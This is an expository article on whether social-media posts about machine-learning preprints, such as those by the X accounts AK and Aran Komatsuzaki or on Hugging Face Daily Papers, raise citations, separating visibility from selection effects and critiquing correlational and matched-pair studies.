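# Social-media promotion of machine-learning papers and its effect on citations

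## How machine-learning papers reach readers, and what it means for a post to raise citations

Social-media promotion of machine-learning papers is the posting of links to new research on platforms such as X (formerly Twitter), Hugging Face and Bluesky. Authors promote their own and their colleagues' papers, and a few accounts mainly post links to papers. Promoted papers tend to gather more citations than others. The posts may cause some of this difference by showing the papers to more people, but some of it may arise because people like to share work that would have drawn those citations anyway. How much each contributes is hard to determine and depends on how the field publishes.

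### Preprints, conferences and citation counts

A preprint is a paper that its authors put online before peer review, or without it. Machine-learning researchers usually post theirs on arXiv, a free nonprofit repository of more than three million papers in eight subject areas. Preprint servers do not referee papers. According to *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), they run basic checks, such as for plagiarism or offensive content, and typically post a paper within a few days.

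Peer review is a separate step, and in computing it happens mostly at conferences rather than journals. Authors send a paper to a conference such as NeurIPS or ICLR, several reviewers score it, and a committee accepts or rejects it some months later. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. They also interviewed 15 academics, who said they post preprints partly to get noticed among a huge number of papers and partly for fear that rivals will publish first. Many said they now post earlier than they used to. One doctoral student recalled that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had dropped a rule against preprinting or tweeting about a paper shortly before submission. Readers can now find a paper, post about it and cite it before any reviewer has judged it.

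A paper gains a citation when a later paper lists it among its references. The count varies by database. Web of Science, a subscription database, counts references from journals, books and conference proceedings that its editors have selected. Google Scholar crawls the web and includes references from preprints, theses and reports, so it usually gives the largest count, but with more duplicates and errors. Semantic Scholar, a free service from the Allen Institute for AI, also includes preprints and lets researchers download records in bulk, which makes it convenient for large studies.

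Citation databases can have large gaps in coverage. Shimada, Kazama and colleagues (2021) cite an analysis in which Web of Science included about 64% of arXiv preprints from 1991 to 2011, and 93% of the included ones were in mathematics, physics, earth science and space science. The figure is a poor guide to machine learning now, because the data are old and arXiv was then mainly a physics and mathematics site. Still, if a post prompts a burst of citations from other preprints, Semantic Scholar can register them within weeks, while Web of Science will register them late or never. A gain of five citations in one database is therefore not equivalent to a gain of five in another. Percentage gains are somewhat easier to compare, provided the database misses citations at the same rate for papers with and without posts.

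### The channels and their scale

In October 2026 arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, about 1,360 a day, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). September had also set a record. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog, gives 40,363 submissions for that month, up from 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016. These totals cover every subject, but artificial intelligence has grown fastest. Submissions to arXiv's cs.AI category rose more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, while other categories roughly doubled, according to arXiv figures reported by 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Submissions reached October's record even though arXiv had begun on 1 October to limit each submitter to two a month, counting rejected ones.

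Nobody can read 1,360 papers a day, so readers rely on filters. Search engines and arXiv's own listings are the oldest. A survey of arXiv users found that they mostly reached preprints through Google, Google Scholar and the arXiv site. But Shimada and colleagues point out that the questionnaire didn't offer social media as an answer.

Sharing accounts, a newer filter, are social-media accounts that regularly post other people's new papers to a large audience. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) searched X for accounts that shared fresh arXiv preprints, posted about papers regularly, did more than promote their owners, and had a large following. Only two qualified, AK (@_akhaliq) and Aran Komatsuzaki (@arankomatsuzaki). Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK posted 9,171 different papers and Komatsuzaki 1,273. The accounts posted half of the papers within 24 hours of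 their appearance on arXiv and 95% within a week. These figures predate the recent doubling of arXiv's volume and don't show how much either account posts in 2026.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, runs a list called Daily Papers, on which users vote for notable preprints. In *Paper Espresso*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 13,388 papers on the list from May 2023 to April 2026. The number added each month grew from 259 at the start to a peak of 923 in October 2025, and a typical weekday added about 19. They estimated that the list included roughly 2 to 3% of arXiv papers, at a time when arXiv received nearly 30,000 a month. At arXiv's October 2026 volume, 923 papers would be about 2.2%. The share of machine-learning papers that make the list must be higher, because arXiv's total also includes all its physics and mathematics papers.

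A paper on the list may also get little attention. The median paper received 13 upvotes, one in ten received more than 52, and the most popular received 664. A study that treats "appeared on Daily Papers" as a single event therefore groups papers with very different amounts of exposure.

Bluesky, a platform much like X, lets outsiders build feeds that any user can add to the app. It had about 40 million accounts and more than a million daily users in October 2025, according to Greenwood and Garg (2026) in *Paper Skygest*. Some of its machine-learning feeds show everyone the same posts, but Greenwood and Garg's own feed, Paper Skygest, collects posts about research from the accounts each user follows, newest first. It averaged 1,029 users a day from its launch in March 2025 to mid-September, and users were much more likely to "like" posts near the top. This audience is small compared with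 that of a big account on X, but it probably includes a high proportion of people who write papers. Greenwood and Garg cite an estimate from Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research, that Bluesky carried at least as many daily links to published research as X for most of March 2025. The estimate covers all fields, and some research communities have moved to Bluesky much more than others.

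Finally, bots post new papers automatically, often every paper in a category. The best count of who posts arXiv links is old. Shimada and colleagues collected about 3.1 million tweets that linked to arXiv papers, posted from March 2007 to January 2020. About 20,600 of the accounts, or 3.5%, shared papers that others liked or retweeted but never liked or retweeted anyone else's arXiv posts. The researchers took these to be bots or accounts dedicated to distribution. Only about a quarter of all the tweets received at least one like.

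### One paper, two citation counts

Suppose a doctoral student uploads a preprint about compressing language models, and a large sharing account posts it the next morning. Two years later the paper has 30 citations. If it would have had 24 without the account's post, then the post caused six citations. Here, the number of citations a post caused means the difference between the paper's citation counts with and without the post over the same period.

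Because the account did share the paper, nobody can observe the 24 citations it would have had without the post. A researcher has to estimate that number from other papers, and might compare the shared paper with a control paper, such as a preprint from the same month that the account did not share. If the control paper has 12 citations, the gap is 18. Six of those are the visibility effect, the part of the gap caused by more people seeing the paper. This includes any effect of readers taking the post as a recommendation, since they had to see it first. The other 12 are the selection effect, the part that would have existed without the post, because the shared paper was already heading for 24 citations and the control paper for 12.

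The same arithmetic works for averages over many papers. Write $A=1$ for papers that the account shared and $A=0$ for those it did not. Write $Y(1)$ for the citations a paper would get if shared and $Y(0)$ for the citations it would get if not, and let $E$ stand for an average. Then

$$E[Y(1)\mid A=1]-E[Y(0)\mid A=0]$$

is the gap that a researcher can observe, and it is exactly the sum of two parts:

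$$E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid A=1]\;+\;\big(E[Y(0)\mid A=1]-E[Y(0)\mid A=0]\big).$$

The first part is the average effect on shared papers, which is the mean difference between the citations they received and the citations they would have received without the post. The second part is the selection effect. Both contain $E[Y(0)\mid A=1]$, the average citations that shared papers would have had without the post, which no database records. More data of the same kind, even on a million papers, would measure the gap more precisely but leave the split between the two parts as uncertain as before.

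The selection effect comes from confounders, which are factors, such as an author's fame, that affect both whether a paper gets shared and how often it gets cited. Weissburg and colleagues could measure some possible confounders, including the authors' past citations, the number of authors, the topic, and the year and venue of publication. They list others that are hard to measure, such as novelty, contribution and hype. There is some evidence that novel papers get more attention. Du and colleagues found that papers with the most unusual combinations of topics received twice the median upvotes on Daily Papers. If such papers would be cited more even without being listed there, then novelty is a confounder, and a comparison that ignores it will overstate the effect of being listed.

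Whether a factor counts as a confounder depends partly on whether it came before or after the post. If a post leads a journalist to write about a paper, and the article brings in citations, the post raised those citations through the article. Adjusting for the article would remove part of the effect under study.

The average effect on the shared describes the kind of paper that the account picks, and a post might do more, or less, for an ordinary paper that the account would normally pass over. An author deciding whether to seek a post would want to know the effect on ordinary papers, but may be given the effect on shared ones. Readers also have limited time, so a post that draws people to one paper may draw them away from its competitors. If the control papers are among those competitors, their citation counts fall below what they would otherwise have been, and the gap between the two groups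 overstates what the shared papers gained.

### Whose post, and which outcome

"Does a tweet raise citations?" can mean at least four things, and studies often run them together.

The effect of a post on citations can mean the effect of any post at all. By early 2020, people or bots had tweeted about 982,000 arXiv papers at least once, around 60% of everything then on arXiv. Most of those tweets got no likes, so many of them presumably reached very few people. Comparing papers that had at least one tweet with papers that had none therefore mostly compares papers with a little exposure to papers with slightly less. A large citation gap between the two groups is more likely to come from selection than from the tweets.

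The claim that a post raises citations can refer to the author's own post. Authors know their work better than anyone and may well promote their strongest papers most. Their followers also include many colleagues who would have found the paper anyway.

The post can also come from a prominent account. Weissburg and colleagues found that papers shared by two such accounts, AK and Komatsuzaki, had more citations than matched papers. A prominent account has enough reach to make a visibility effect plausible, but it also chooses which of a day's preprints to share. AK also posted 65% of the papers that Komatsuzaki shared, so an estimate for Komatsuzaki's posts is largely an estimate for both accounts.

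The last possibility is a sustained campaign, with repeated posts over weeks or several accounts acting together. Its effect isn't necessarily proportional to the number of posts, since later posts may reach the same people again or reach people who missed the first. We can therefore learn little about campaigns from a trial in which a single tweet has no effect, or about single tweets from a successful campaign.

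Of the outcomes a post might affect, attention responds fastest and is easiest to measure, through views, clicks and downloads, though these measures are rough. arXiv reports 3.37 billion downloads through August 2025 on its *Monthly Downloads* page, but cautions that many factors affect how well the total reflects real readers. More attention may not lead to more citations. Greenwood and Garg summarize a randomized trial in which tweets by science communicators roughly tripled downloads, but the increase in citations three years later was not statistically significant.

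A post can also bring citations earlier without increasing the eventual total. Suppose the compression paper would have 24 citations after three years whether or not anyone shared it, but after six months would have ten with the post and four without it. Researchers would correctly find that sharing multiplied citations by two and a half at six months and made no difference at three years.

In machine learning, though, a post that brings citations earlier may sometimes also raise their total. Du and colleagues found that the median topic on Daily Papers took eight months to reach its peak share of the list and only one month to fall to half of that peak. If researchers discover a paper after its topic has faded, some of them will no longer be writing anything that would cite it, whereas they might have cited it had they seen an early post. It takes years of follow-up to establish whether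 this happens often enough to matter, and studies of machine-learning papers have had little time. When Weissburg and colleagues published in 2024, the latest posts in their data were less than a year old.

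## Correlations between online attention and later citations

The simplest way to study posts and citations is to count both and check whether they rise together. The resulting correlation mixes the visibility effect with the selection effect. It can also be much too high or too low because of how researchers collected the posts.

### The first studies of tweets

*Can Tweets Predict Citations?* (Eysenbach, 2011), apparently the first study of its kind, examined 55 articles in Eysenbach's own journal, the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Eysenbach counted the tweets linking to each article in its first week and its citations 17 to 29 months after publication. Of the 12 articles in the top quarter of their issue for tweets, nine were also in the top quarter for citations, compared with three of the other 43. Highly tweeted articles were therefore about 11 times as likely to be highly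 cited, although the small sample left a wide 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 33.6.

The strength of the relation depended heavily on how Eysenbach measured it. Tweets and Google Scholar citations had a Pearson correlation of 0.69, on a scale from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two counts follow a straight line. Their rank (Spearman) correlation, which compares only the order of the articles, was 0.36. With citations from Scopus, a subscription database, the rank correlation was 0.22, which could easily have arisen by chance.

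Five invented papers show why the two measures can disagree:

| Paper | Likes | Rank by likes | Citations | Rank by citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 1 | 90 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

To get the rank correlation, take the difference $d$ between each paper's two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. Here the differences are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 2, and the squares sum to 10. With $n$ papers and no ties, the coefficient is

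$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 10}{5\times 24} = 0.5.$$

The Pearson correlation for the same papers is 0.99, but without paper A it would be −0.09. Rank correlation is much less sensitive to a single highly cited paper, so it can also miss a large effect on that paper's citations. Paper A would rank first with either 30 or 90 citations, so if a post had brought it 60 of its 90 citations, the rank correlation would be 0.5 with or without them.

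Eysenbach's journal was also unusual because its readers studied the internet and took up Twitter early. The journal listed its most tweeted articles on its website and automatically tweeted whenever an article entered a monthly top ten, so early tweets could generate more tweets. Eysenbach thought it likely that tweets led to some citations and that good or newsworthy articles attracted both tweets and citations.

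Shuai, Pepe and Bollen (2012), in *How the Scientific Community Reacts to Newly Submitted Preprints*, followed 4,606 arXiv preprints from October 2010 to May 2011, using a random 10% sample of all tweets. The papers that people downloaded and tweeted were mostly in physics, astronomy and mathematics. More than 80% of the papers drew tweets on only one day, while most kept drawing downloads for over 100 days.

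Shuai and his co-authors looked up citations by hand for only the 70 most tweeted preprints in their study, 7 to 12 months after submission. Tweets and citations had a Pearson correlation of 0.45, which fell to 0.26 without the two most tweeted papers. Because the sample leaves out papers with few or no tweets, it can't show whether tweeted papers do better than untweeted ones.

Adjusting for arXiv downloads removed only a fifth of the association between tweets and citations. Each additional tweet in the sample was associated with 0.15 more citations before the adjustment and 0.12 after it. The adjustment should have removed most of the association if tweets raised citations mainly by leading people to download papers from arXiv, which some of them then cited. However, seventy papers are too few to settle the matter, and some people who saw a tweet may have read the paper somewhere other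 than arXiv. Shuai and colleagues considered it equally plausible that better or more appealing papers got more tweets, downloads and citations.

Later studies report conflicting results. Peoples, Midway and colleagues (2016), in *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research*, found a strong positive relation across 1,599 articles from 20 ecology journals. But a literature review in *Whose research benefits more from Twitter?* describes the correlations in more recent work as weak, and negative in some fields.

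### Likes, stars and bots

*GitScholar* (Guandalino, Müller and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent comparison for machine learning. Its dataset links 558,000 AI papers on arXiv to activity on GitHub, where programmers share code in project folders called repositories. GitHub users can star a repository, much like bookmarking or liking it. For each paper, the researchers added up the stars of every repository whose description page mentioned it.

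To compare stars with likes, they used *TweetPap* (Jain and Singh, 2021), a collection of tweets about arXiv papers from 2010 to 2019. They found these rank correlations with citations one year later:

| Measure | Papers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Likes on Twitter, 2010–2019 | All papers in the filtered tweets | −0.103 |
| Likes on Twitter, 2010–2019 | At least one like | 0.035 |
| GitHub stars up to November 2019 | All papers mentioned on GitHub | 0.259 |
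| GitHub stars up to November 2019 | At least one star | 0.272 |
| GitHub stars up to June 2025 | AI papers from June 2024 to June 2025 | 0.374 |

Guandalino and colleagues read the rise from 0.259 to 0.374 as a sign that stars have become a better guide to citations. They may be right, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier figure covers arXiv papers in general, while the later one covers only AI papers, whose readers use GitHub far more. The later figure also uses stars counted on a single date, when the oldest papers had had a year to collect them and the newest almost no time.

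The correlation for likes was negative, meaning that papers with more likes tended to get slightly fewer citations. The researchers traced this to a large number of papers that had no likes but later gathered many citations. They couldn't tell whether leftover bots or the habits of real users were responsible.

Missing tweets may be another reason. TweetPap contains 367,124 tweets, whereas Shimada and colleagues collected about 3.1 million over a slightly longer period. Jain and Singh noticed unexpectedly few tweets from 2015 to 2018. A paper with no likes in TweetPap may therefore have had many on Twitter. Random gaps would weaken the correlation, and uneven gaps could bias it in either direction.

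Bots distort the counts even more visibly. Nine of the ten most active accounts in the roughly 330,000 tweets that Guandalino's team started with were bots, and those nine had posted about 58% of the tweets. A paper listed in three arXiv categories might get a tweet from each category's bot before anyone has read it, while an equally good paper listed in one category gets only one tweet. After the team removed the 30 most active bots, only 70,000 tweets about 52,000 papers remained.

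Bots can also make it seem that nearly every paper has an audience on Twitter. In Shuai's sample, 4,415 of the 4,606 preprints had at least one tweet, but only 1,710 had one from an account that wasn't a bot.

With the bots still included, Jain and Singh found that average citations rose from 7.88 for papers with one tweet to 21.2 for papers with five. The same data gave a rank correlation near zero for likes. These results can both be true because tweets and likes measure different things, and a few heavily cited papers can raise an average without much affecting the order of the rest.

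### Mixing fields and years

A correlation across many years can have the opposite sign from the correlation within each year. In a hypothetical example, one paper from 2012 has no likes and 40 citations, and another has two likes and 50 citations. One paper from 2019 has ten likes and five citations, and another has 20 likes and eight citations. In each year, the paper with more likes has more citations. But the rank correlation across all four is −0.6, because the older papers had longer to collect citations and the newer ones appeared when Twitter had more users. Counting every paper's citations at the same age removes the advantage of extra time, but citation habits can still change from year to year. Eysenbach avoided the problem by ranking each article only against others in the same quarterly issue.

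Mixing fields causes a similar problem. If computer scientists both tweeted more and cited new papers faster than mathematicians, a combined sample would show a positive correlation even if tweets and citations were unrelated within each field. Shimada and colleagues found that the mix of fields among tweeted arXiv papers has also changed, with mathematics and physics prominent just after 2009 and computer science ahead of every other field from 2018.

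Xia, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Bibliographic Analysis of Nature Based on Twitter and Facebook Altmetrics Data*, found that even within a single journal, *Nature*, the correlation depended strongly on the year, the discipline and the type of Twitter user. The TweetPap comparison gives one coefficient, −0.103, for ten years of papers from all of arXiv, which is weak evidence about machine learning in any particular year.

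### Papers with code

Machine-learning papers published in the same month differ in whether their authors released code, and two studies found that papers with code were cited more. Kang, Kang and Jang (2023), in *Papers With Code or Without Code?*, studied papers listed on Papers with Code, a site that matched papers to code repositories, and found that those with a repository had significantly more citations. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) reports that papers with official code at five leading conferences averaged more than twice the citations of papers without it, in data from 2021 to 2025.

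*Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) found higher citation rates both for machine-learning papers that released code and for papers whose results other people could reproduce. Code may raise citations directly, since researchers who build on a program or compare their own method with it will usually cite the paper. The link may also arise because careful researchers are more likely to release code. Either way, code is a likely confounder of the correlation between online attention and citations, because a working demo also gives people something to post about.

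Papers shared on social media can average more citations than other papers even when sharing has no effect. Suppose papers with code average 20 citations and papers without it average 10. An account shares 60 of 100 papers with code and 20 of 100 papers without it, and its posts don't affect citations. The shared papers will average 17.5 citations and the others 13.3. A researcher who looked only at papers with code would find no gap between those that were shared and those that weren't.

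The comparison should use code that was available before the post. It shouldn't adjust for stars added afterwards, since the post may have brought them. The year also matters, because code release has become more common. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and Tao, 2023) found that the share of papers with code at major machine-learning, robotics and control conferences at least doubled between 2016 and 2021.

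### Twenty million journal articles

A much larger study, *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), linked 20.9 million journal articles from 2012 to 2019 to mentions on Twitter and in the news, and adjusted for many other differences between papers. Twitter users had mentioned 27.5% of the articles, and news outlets had covered 3.3%. Only 7.1% of the tweeted articles had no citations, compared with 27.3% of all articles.

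Much of that difference could come from famous authors and prestigious journals. The researchers therefore compared articles from the same journal and year, and adjusted for field, team size, the authors' earlier citations and career lengths, and the rank of their institutions. Articles with a tweet in their first year were still 6.7 percentage points more likely to be among the most cited 5% in their field and year. Leaving out authors' tweets about their own work hardly changed the association across all tweets.

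The timing of the tweets makes it harder to conclude that they cause citations. Articles with tweets more than a year after publication were 15 percentage points more likely to be in the top 5%, though if tweets bring citations, one might expect a stronger association for early tweets, which have longer to do so. More than a year after publication, people could see which articles were doing well, so some of the late tweets were probably a response to citations or to the qualities that earned them. Early tweets might still have had an effect of their own, but a positive association isn't enough to establish it, even after many adjustments.

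Yang and colleagues also found that scientists with more followers tweeted about more highly cited papers. A bigger audience could have brought those papers more citations, or scientists with big audiences could be better at picking important papers. The researchers lean towards the second explanation and describe scientists on Twitter as experts who highlight important work. Their data exclude conference papers, which make up most peer-reviewed machine-learning research.

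### Upvotes on Hugging Face

There appears to be no published study linking upvotes on Hugging Face's Daily Papers to later citations. Du and colleagues argue that upvotes distinguish high-impact papers from others because a small share of papers receives most of the votes, but votes for funny titles or famous companies could produce the same pattern.

Anyone comparing upvotes with later citations would need to separate topics, since some attract far more votes than others. The median was 55 upvotes for papers on pre-training strategies and 38 for papers on computer-use agents, compared with about 13 for the whole list. They would also need to count votes when each paper reached the same age, before citations had time to influence them.

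### Prediction and cause

Predicting which papers will be highly cited doesn't require removing these confounders. Guandalino and colleagues trained a model to identify which 1,000 of about 95,000 AI papers would have the most citations after a year. A week or two after publication, GitHub activity improved the predictions more than information about the authors did. Adding it to all the model's other inputs raised the share of correct picks by up to 12 percentage points. GitHub stars can predict citations without causing them, because people who find a method worth running will often star the code and later cite the paper. Soliciting stars for a useless repository would presumably add few citations.

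A weak correlation also does not rule out an effect. The tweets in TweetPap end in 2019, and the posts by AK and Komatsuzaki that Weissburg and colleagues studied begin in December 2018, so TweetPap includes at most about a year of those posts. Even with complete data, one or two large accounts would barely change a correlation across all papers.

The rank correlation of 0.035 that Guandalino's team found among papers with at least one like is compatible with posts by large accounts having no effect on citations or a very large effect on one paper in a hundred. Suppose that likes and citations are otherwise unrelated, and that large accounts share 1% of papers. If their posts make those papers the most liked and also move them all from random places in the citation ranking to the top, the rank correlation across all papers rises only from zero to about 0.03.

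## Papers shared by two prominent X accounts, compared with matched papers

Shared and unshared papers can differ in age, topic, venue and much else, so matching pairs each shared paper with an unshared control paper that is similar on measured traits. Weissburg and colleagues used this method to study papers that AK and Aran Komatsuzaki tweeted between December 2018 and October 2023. The median paper shared by AK had 1.7 times as many citations as the median control paper, and the ratio for Komatsuzaki was 2.6. Some of each gap still reflects which papers the accounts chose to share, not the effect of sharing them. A few features of the design could also make the gaps too small.

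### How matching works

In the earlier example, a preprint about compressing language models had 30 citations, six of them because of a post, but the gap with the control paper was 18. A better control would be another preprint about compression by a similarly established author. If that preprint had 22 citations, the gap would be eight, much closer to the true effect of six.

One pair proves little because luck plays a large part in citations, so researchers combine many. Write $Y_i$ for the citations of shared paper $i$ and $Y_{c(i)}$ for those of its control. With $n$ pairs, the average gap is

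$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-Y_{c(i)}\big).$$

Apart from chance, this equals the average effect on the shared papers if

$$E[Y(0)\mid A=1,X=x]=E[Y(0)\mid A=0,X=x]$$

for every combination $x$ of the matched traits $X$. In words, shared and unshared papers with the same traits would have averaged the same number of citations if the account had shared none of them. No dataset can confirm this, so researchers have to argue for it by considering what else might lead an account to choose one paper over another.

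Matching also requires overlap between shared and unshared papers. If an account shares every paper from one famous laboratory, that laboratory has no unshared papers to serve as controls. Researchers must then drop its papers or accept worse matches.

### The accounts and their papers

Weissburg's team required the accounts to have a large following. The people who run such accounts are probably also good at choosing papers, since people tend to follow an account whose earlier picks were worth reading. If so, both the visibility effect and the selection effect should be unusually large for these accounts.

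The team found matches for about three-quarters of each account's papers:

| | AK | Komatsuzaki |
|---|---|---|
| Papers shared | 9,171 | 1,273 |
| Papers with a match | 6,890 | 955 |
| Median citations, shared papers | 24 | 31 |
| Median citations, control papers | 14 | 12 |
| Ratio of medians | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The results cover only the three quarters of shared papers that had a suitable control. If the other quarter were mostly unusual papers, such as those with very long author lists or very prominent first authors, the citation gap for all the papers the accounts shared could be quite different.

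In a conference poster, Weissburg and colleagues add that the accounts shared more than 95% of the papers before anyone had cited them. So the accounts were rarely responding to existing citations, whereas such responses were a serious concern with the late tweets in Yang and colleagues' study of journal articles. The accounts may still have been good at spotting papers that people were about to cite.

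### Building the pairs

The team took most of its data on papers and authors from Semantic Scholar. A control paper had to match the shared paper in publication year, venue and open-access status. All the shared papers were free to read, so the controls were too.

Next, the team divided papers into three bins by number of authors, three by the first author's total citations and three by the first author's h-index, with cut-offs at quantiles. An author's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations each. A shared paper and its control had to be in the same bin on all three traits. Bins make matches easier to find but allow large differences within a pair. If the top h-index bin began at 10, for example, researchers with h-indexes of 11 and 60 would both be in it.

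Within each group of papers that agreed on these traits, the team looked for the closest topics. It used text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a paper's text, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. The team reports closeness as the cosine distance between two lists $u$ and $v$:

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

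The distance is 0 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and it grows as the angle between them widens. To match papers, the team instead minimized the straight-line distance between the lists. The two distances rank pairs in the same order if all the vectors have the same length.

Simply giving each shared paper its nearest control can work badly, because two shared papers may have the same nearest control. Here are some invented distances:

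| | Control 1 | Control 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared paper 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Shared paper 2 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Matching shared paper 1 with its nearest control, control 1, leaves control 2 for shared paper 2 and gives a total distance of 0.25. Swapping the controls reduces the total to 0.14. Finding the set of pairs with the smallest total is called the assignment problem, and standard software solves it exactly.

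Weissburg and colleagues say in their abstract that they matched papers on nine traits, but their appendix describes matching on these six traits and the text. In an earlier version of the study, from January 2024, they matched papers only on year, venue and the topic of the abstract, and reported that the shared papers' median citations were two to three times those of the controls.

### The citation gap

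The phrase "2-3 times higher" remained in the published paper's abstract. It fits Komatsuzaki's ratio of 2.6 but overstates AK's 1.7. The median shared paper had 71% more citations than the median control for AK and 158% more for Komatsuzaki.

Chance is unlikely to explain gaps of this size. Suppose that about two-thirds of papers have citation counts within a factor of four of the median, and that the counts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 95% margin would then be roughly one citation either way for AK's median of 24 and three to four for Komatsuzaki's median of 31. The margins for the controls would be smaller.

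Medians are a sensible choice for citations because a few papers with thousands of citations can dominate an average. But the difference between two medians isn't the average effect on the shared papers. If a post added 300 citations to each paper in the top tenth and none to the rest, the average would rise by 30 while the median stayed the same. An author hoping for a breakthrough would therefore care more about the average than an author who wants to know what usually happens.

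The two accounts' controls had similar median citation counts, 14 and 12. Judging by year, venue, author record and topic, the papers Komatsuzaki shared would not be expected to get more citations than AK's, but they did. They may have benefited from extra exposure, because AK also posted most of them. They may also have been better papers, because Komatsuzaki shared only about a seventh as many as AK, and a paper that two experienced curators pick separately is probably better than one that only AK picked. The data fit both explanations.

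Weissburg's team also found consistent results when it used more than three bins or left out the authors' characteristics. This may be because an author's record matters little among papers with the same year, venue and topic, or because the first author's record alone is a poor measure of a paper's prospects. The second explanation seems more likely, because first authors in machine learning are often doctoral students, whose senior co-authors are usually better known.

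### How alike the pairs are

Weissburg and colleagues published six randomly chosen pairs from Komatsuzaki's papers. One pair is fairly typical, with a cosine distance of 0.07, which is about the most common distance for both accounts. The shared paper is *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), and its control is *Retrieving Supporting Evidence for LLMs Generated Answers* (Huo, Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2023). The preprints appeared in May and June 2023. Both test whether a language model can detect its own hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods it tends to produce.

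Agrawal's team had each model list five references on each of 200 computer science topics, then repeatedly asked the same model who had written each one. A reference was probably real if the answers agreed and probably made up if they conflicted. Huo's team put 6,980 questions to one model, gpt-3.5-turbo, and searched a collection of web passages for evidence about each answer. The team then showed the model its answer and the passage and asked whether the two agreed. When the researchers checked samples of these judgments by hand, 71 to 80% were correct, depending on the category.

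The two papers are close in topic and date but differ in ways that could affect citations. The shared paper has four authors, who list affiliations with Microsoft Research, Stanford and OpenAI. They tested six models, including GPT-4, and released their code. The control paper has three authors, all at the University of Waterloo, who tested one model and described their work as "a simple experiment". The shared paper also has a catchier title, about a fault that many academics had recently encountered in ChatGPT. It would quite possibly have received more citations than the control paper even without Komatsuzaki's tweet.

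But some of these differences may have arisen after the tweet. Three of the six models belong to the Llama 2 family, which Meta released in July 2023, so Agrawal's team must have added them in a later version. Authors whose preprint has drawn a lot of attention have more reason to improve it. Improvements made for that reason, and any citations they brought, would be part of the tweet's effect.

The control paper's citation count may also be too low. Huo's team posted a fuller account of the work, *Retrieving Supporting Evidence for Generative Question Answering*, in September 2023, and researchers who used the method could cite either paper. If the database counted the two separately, the June paper's count omits citations that went only to the later paper, and the gap within this pair is too wide.

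Another of the six pairs has a distance of 0.09. Its shared paper, *Unifying Vision, Text, and Layout for Universal Document Processing* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), introduced a general model for reading and editing documents that achieved the best results on eight tasks. The control, SwinTextSpotter, finds and reads text in photographs of everyday scenes. Both papers concern images that contain text, and both appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. But CVPR marked the shared paper as a "Highlight", a distinction that only a minority of accepted papers receive, so the two may differ in quality even though their venues match exactly.

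Some pairs are even less similar. One, at a distance of 0.12, consists of a study of how language models memorize their training data and a study of data augmentation, which creates altered copies of training examples. Another, at 0.10, consists of a paper on Microsoft's planet-wide system for scheduling AI work and one on a platform for running machine learning on tiny devices. Weissburg and colleagues describe the pairs as "almost always covering the same sub-field of research", which is a generous description of these two. A distance of 0.07 or 0.12 also means little without a baseline, such as the typical distance between two random machine-learning papers.

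### Whose papers the accounts shared

The team also examined where the shared papers' authors worked and whether they were men or women, because both could be confounders.

Both accounts shared far more papers from US organizations than from any other region. Weissburg and colleagues note that the United States was also prominent among AI preprints in general, and they say in their poster that they don't attribute any intentional bias to the accounts. The affiliation data are unreliable because authors report their own affiliations, many papers had none on record, and the team assigned everyone at a US-based company to the United States, including people who worked in other countries. The share of US papers rose over the years, which the team puts down to changes in reporting.

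A hypothetical example shows how much geography could matter. If US papers averaged twice as many citations as others, and made up 70% of the shared papers but only 40% of the controls, the shared papers would average 21% more citations even if the posts had no effect. That would explain a sizable part of AK's 71% gap, but far from all of it.

Among first authors whose gender the team could identify, 80% were men for AK and 81% for Komatsuzaki. In a survey of computing departments, men made up 77% of new US doctorates and 76% of faculty, so the team concluded that the accounts' choices did not indicate a bias. The evidence is thin, because the team's software inferred gender from names, recognized only two genders and may be less accurate for non-Western names. The survey also covers people in computing departments, but the right baseline would be everyone who wrote a preprint that the accounts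 could have shared.

A gender difference of this size hardly affects the citation comparison. Even if men's papers averaged twice as many citations as women's, increasing the male share from 77% to 80% would raise the average by less than 2%.

### Differences that the match left in place

Weissburg and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for institution because the affiliation data were poor. A famous laboratory's name can attract both shares from these accounts and citations, so the citation gap between shared and matched papers probably overstates the effect of sharing. At least two of the six shared papers in the published sample came wholly or partly from Microsoft.

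Matching on venue may make this problem worse. If a database lists arXiv as the venue for any paper without a published version, an exact match can pair a technical report that a major company never submitted to a conference with a preprint that several conferences rejected. Two such papers have very different prospects of being cited.

The study didn't match on code release either. Earlier studies found that papers with code get more citations, and Guandalino and colleagues report that GitHub covers nearly all high-impact AI papers. If the accounts preferred papers with code, that would also widen the gap.

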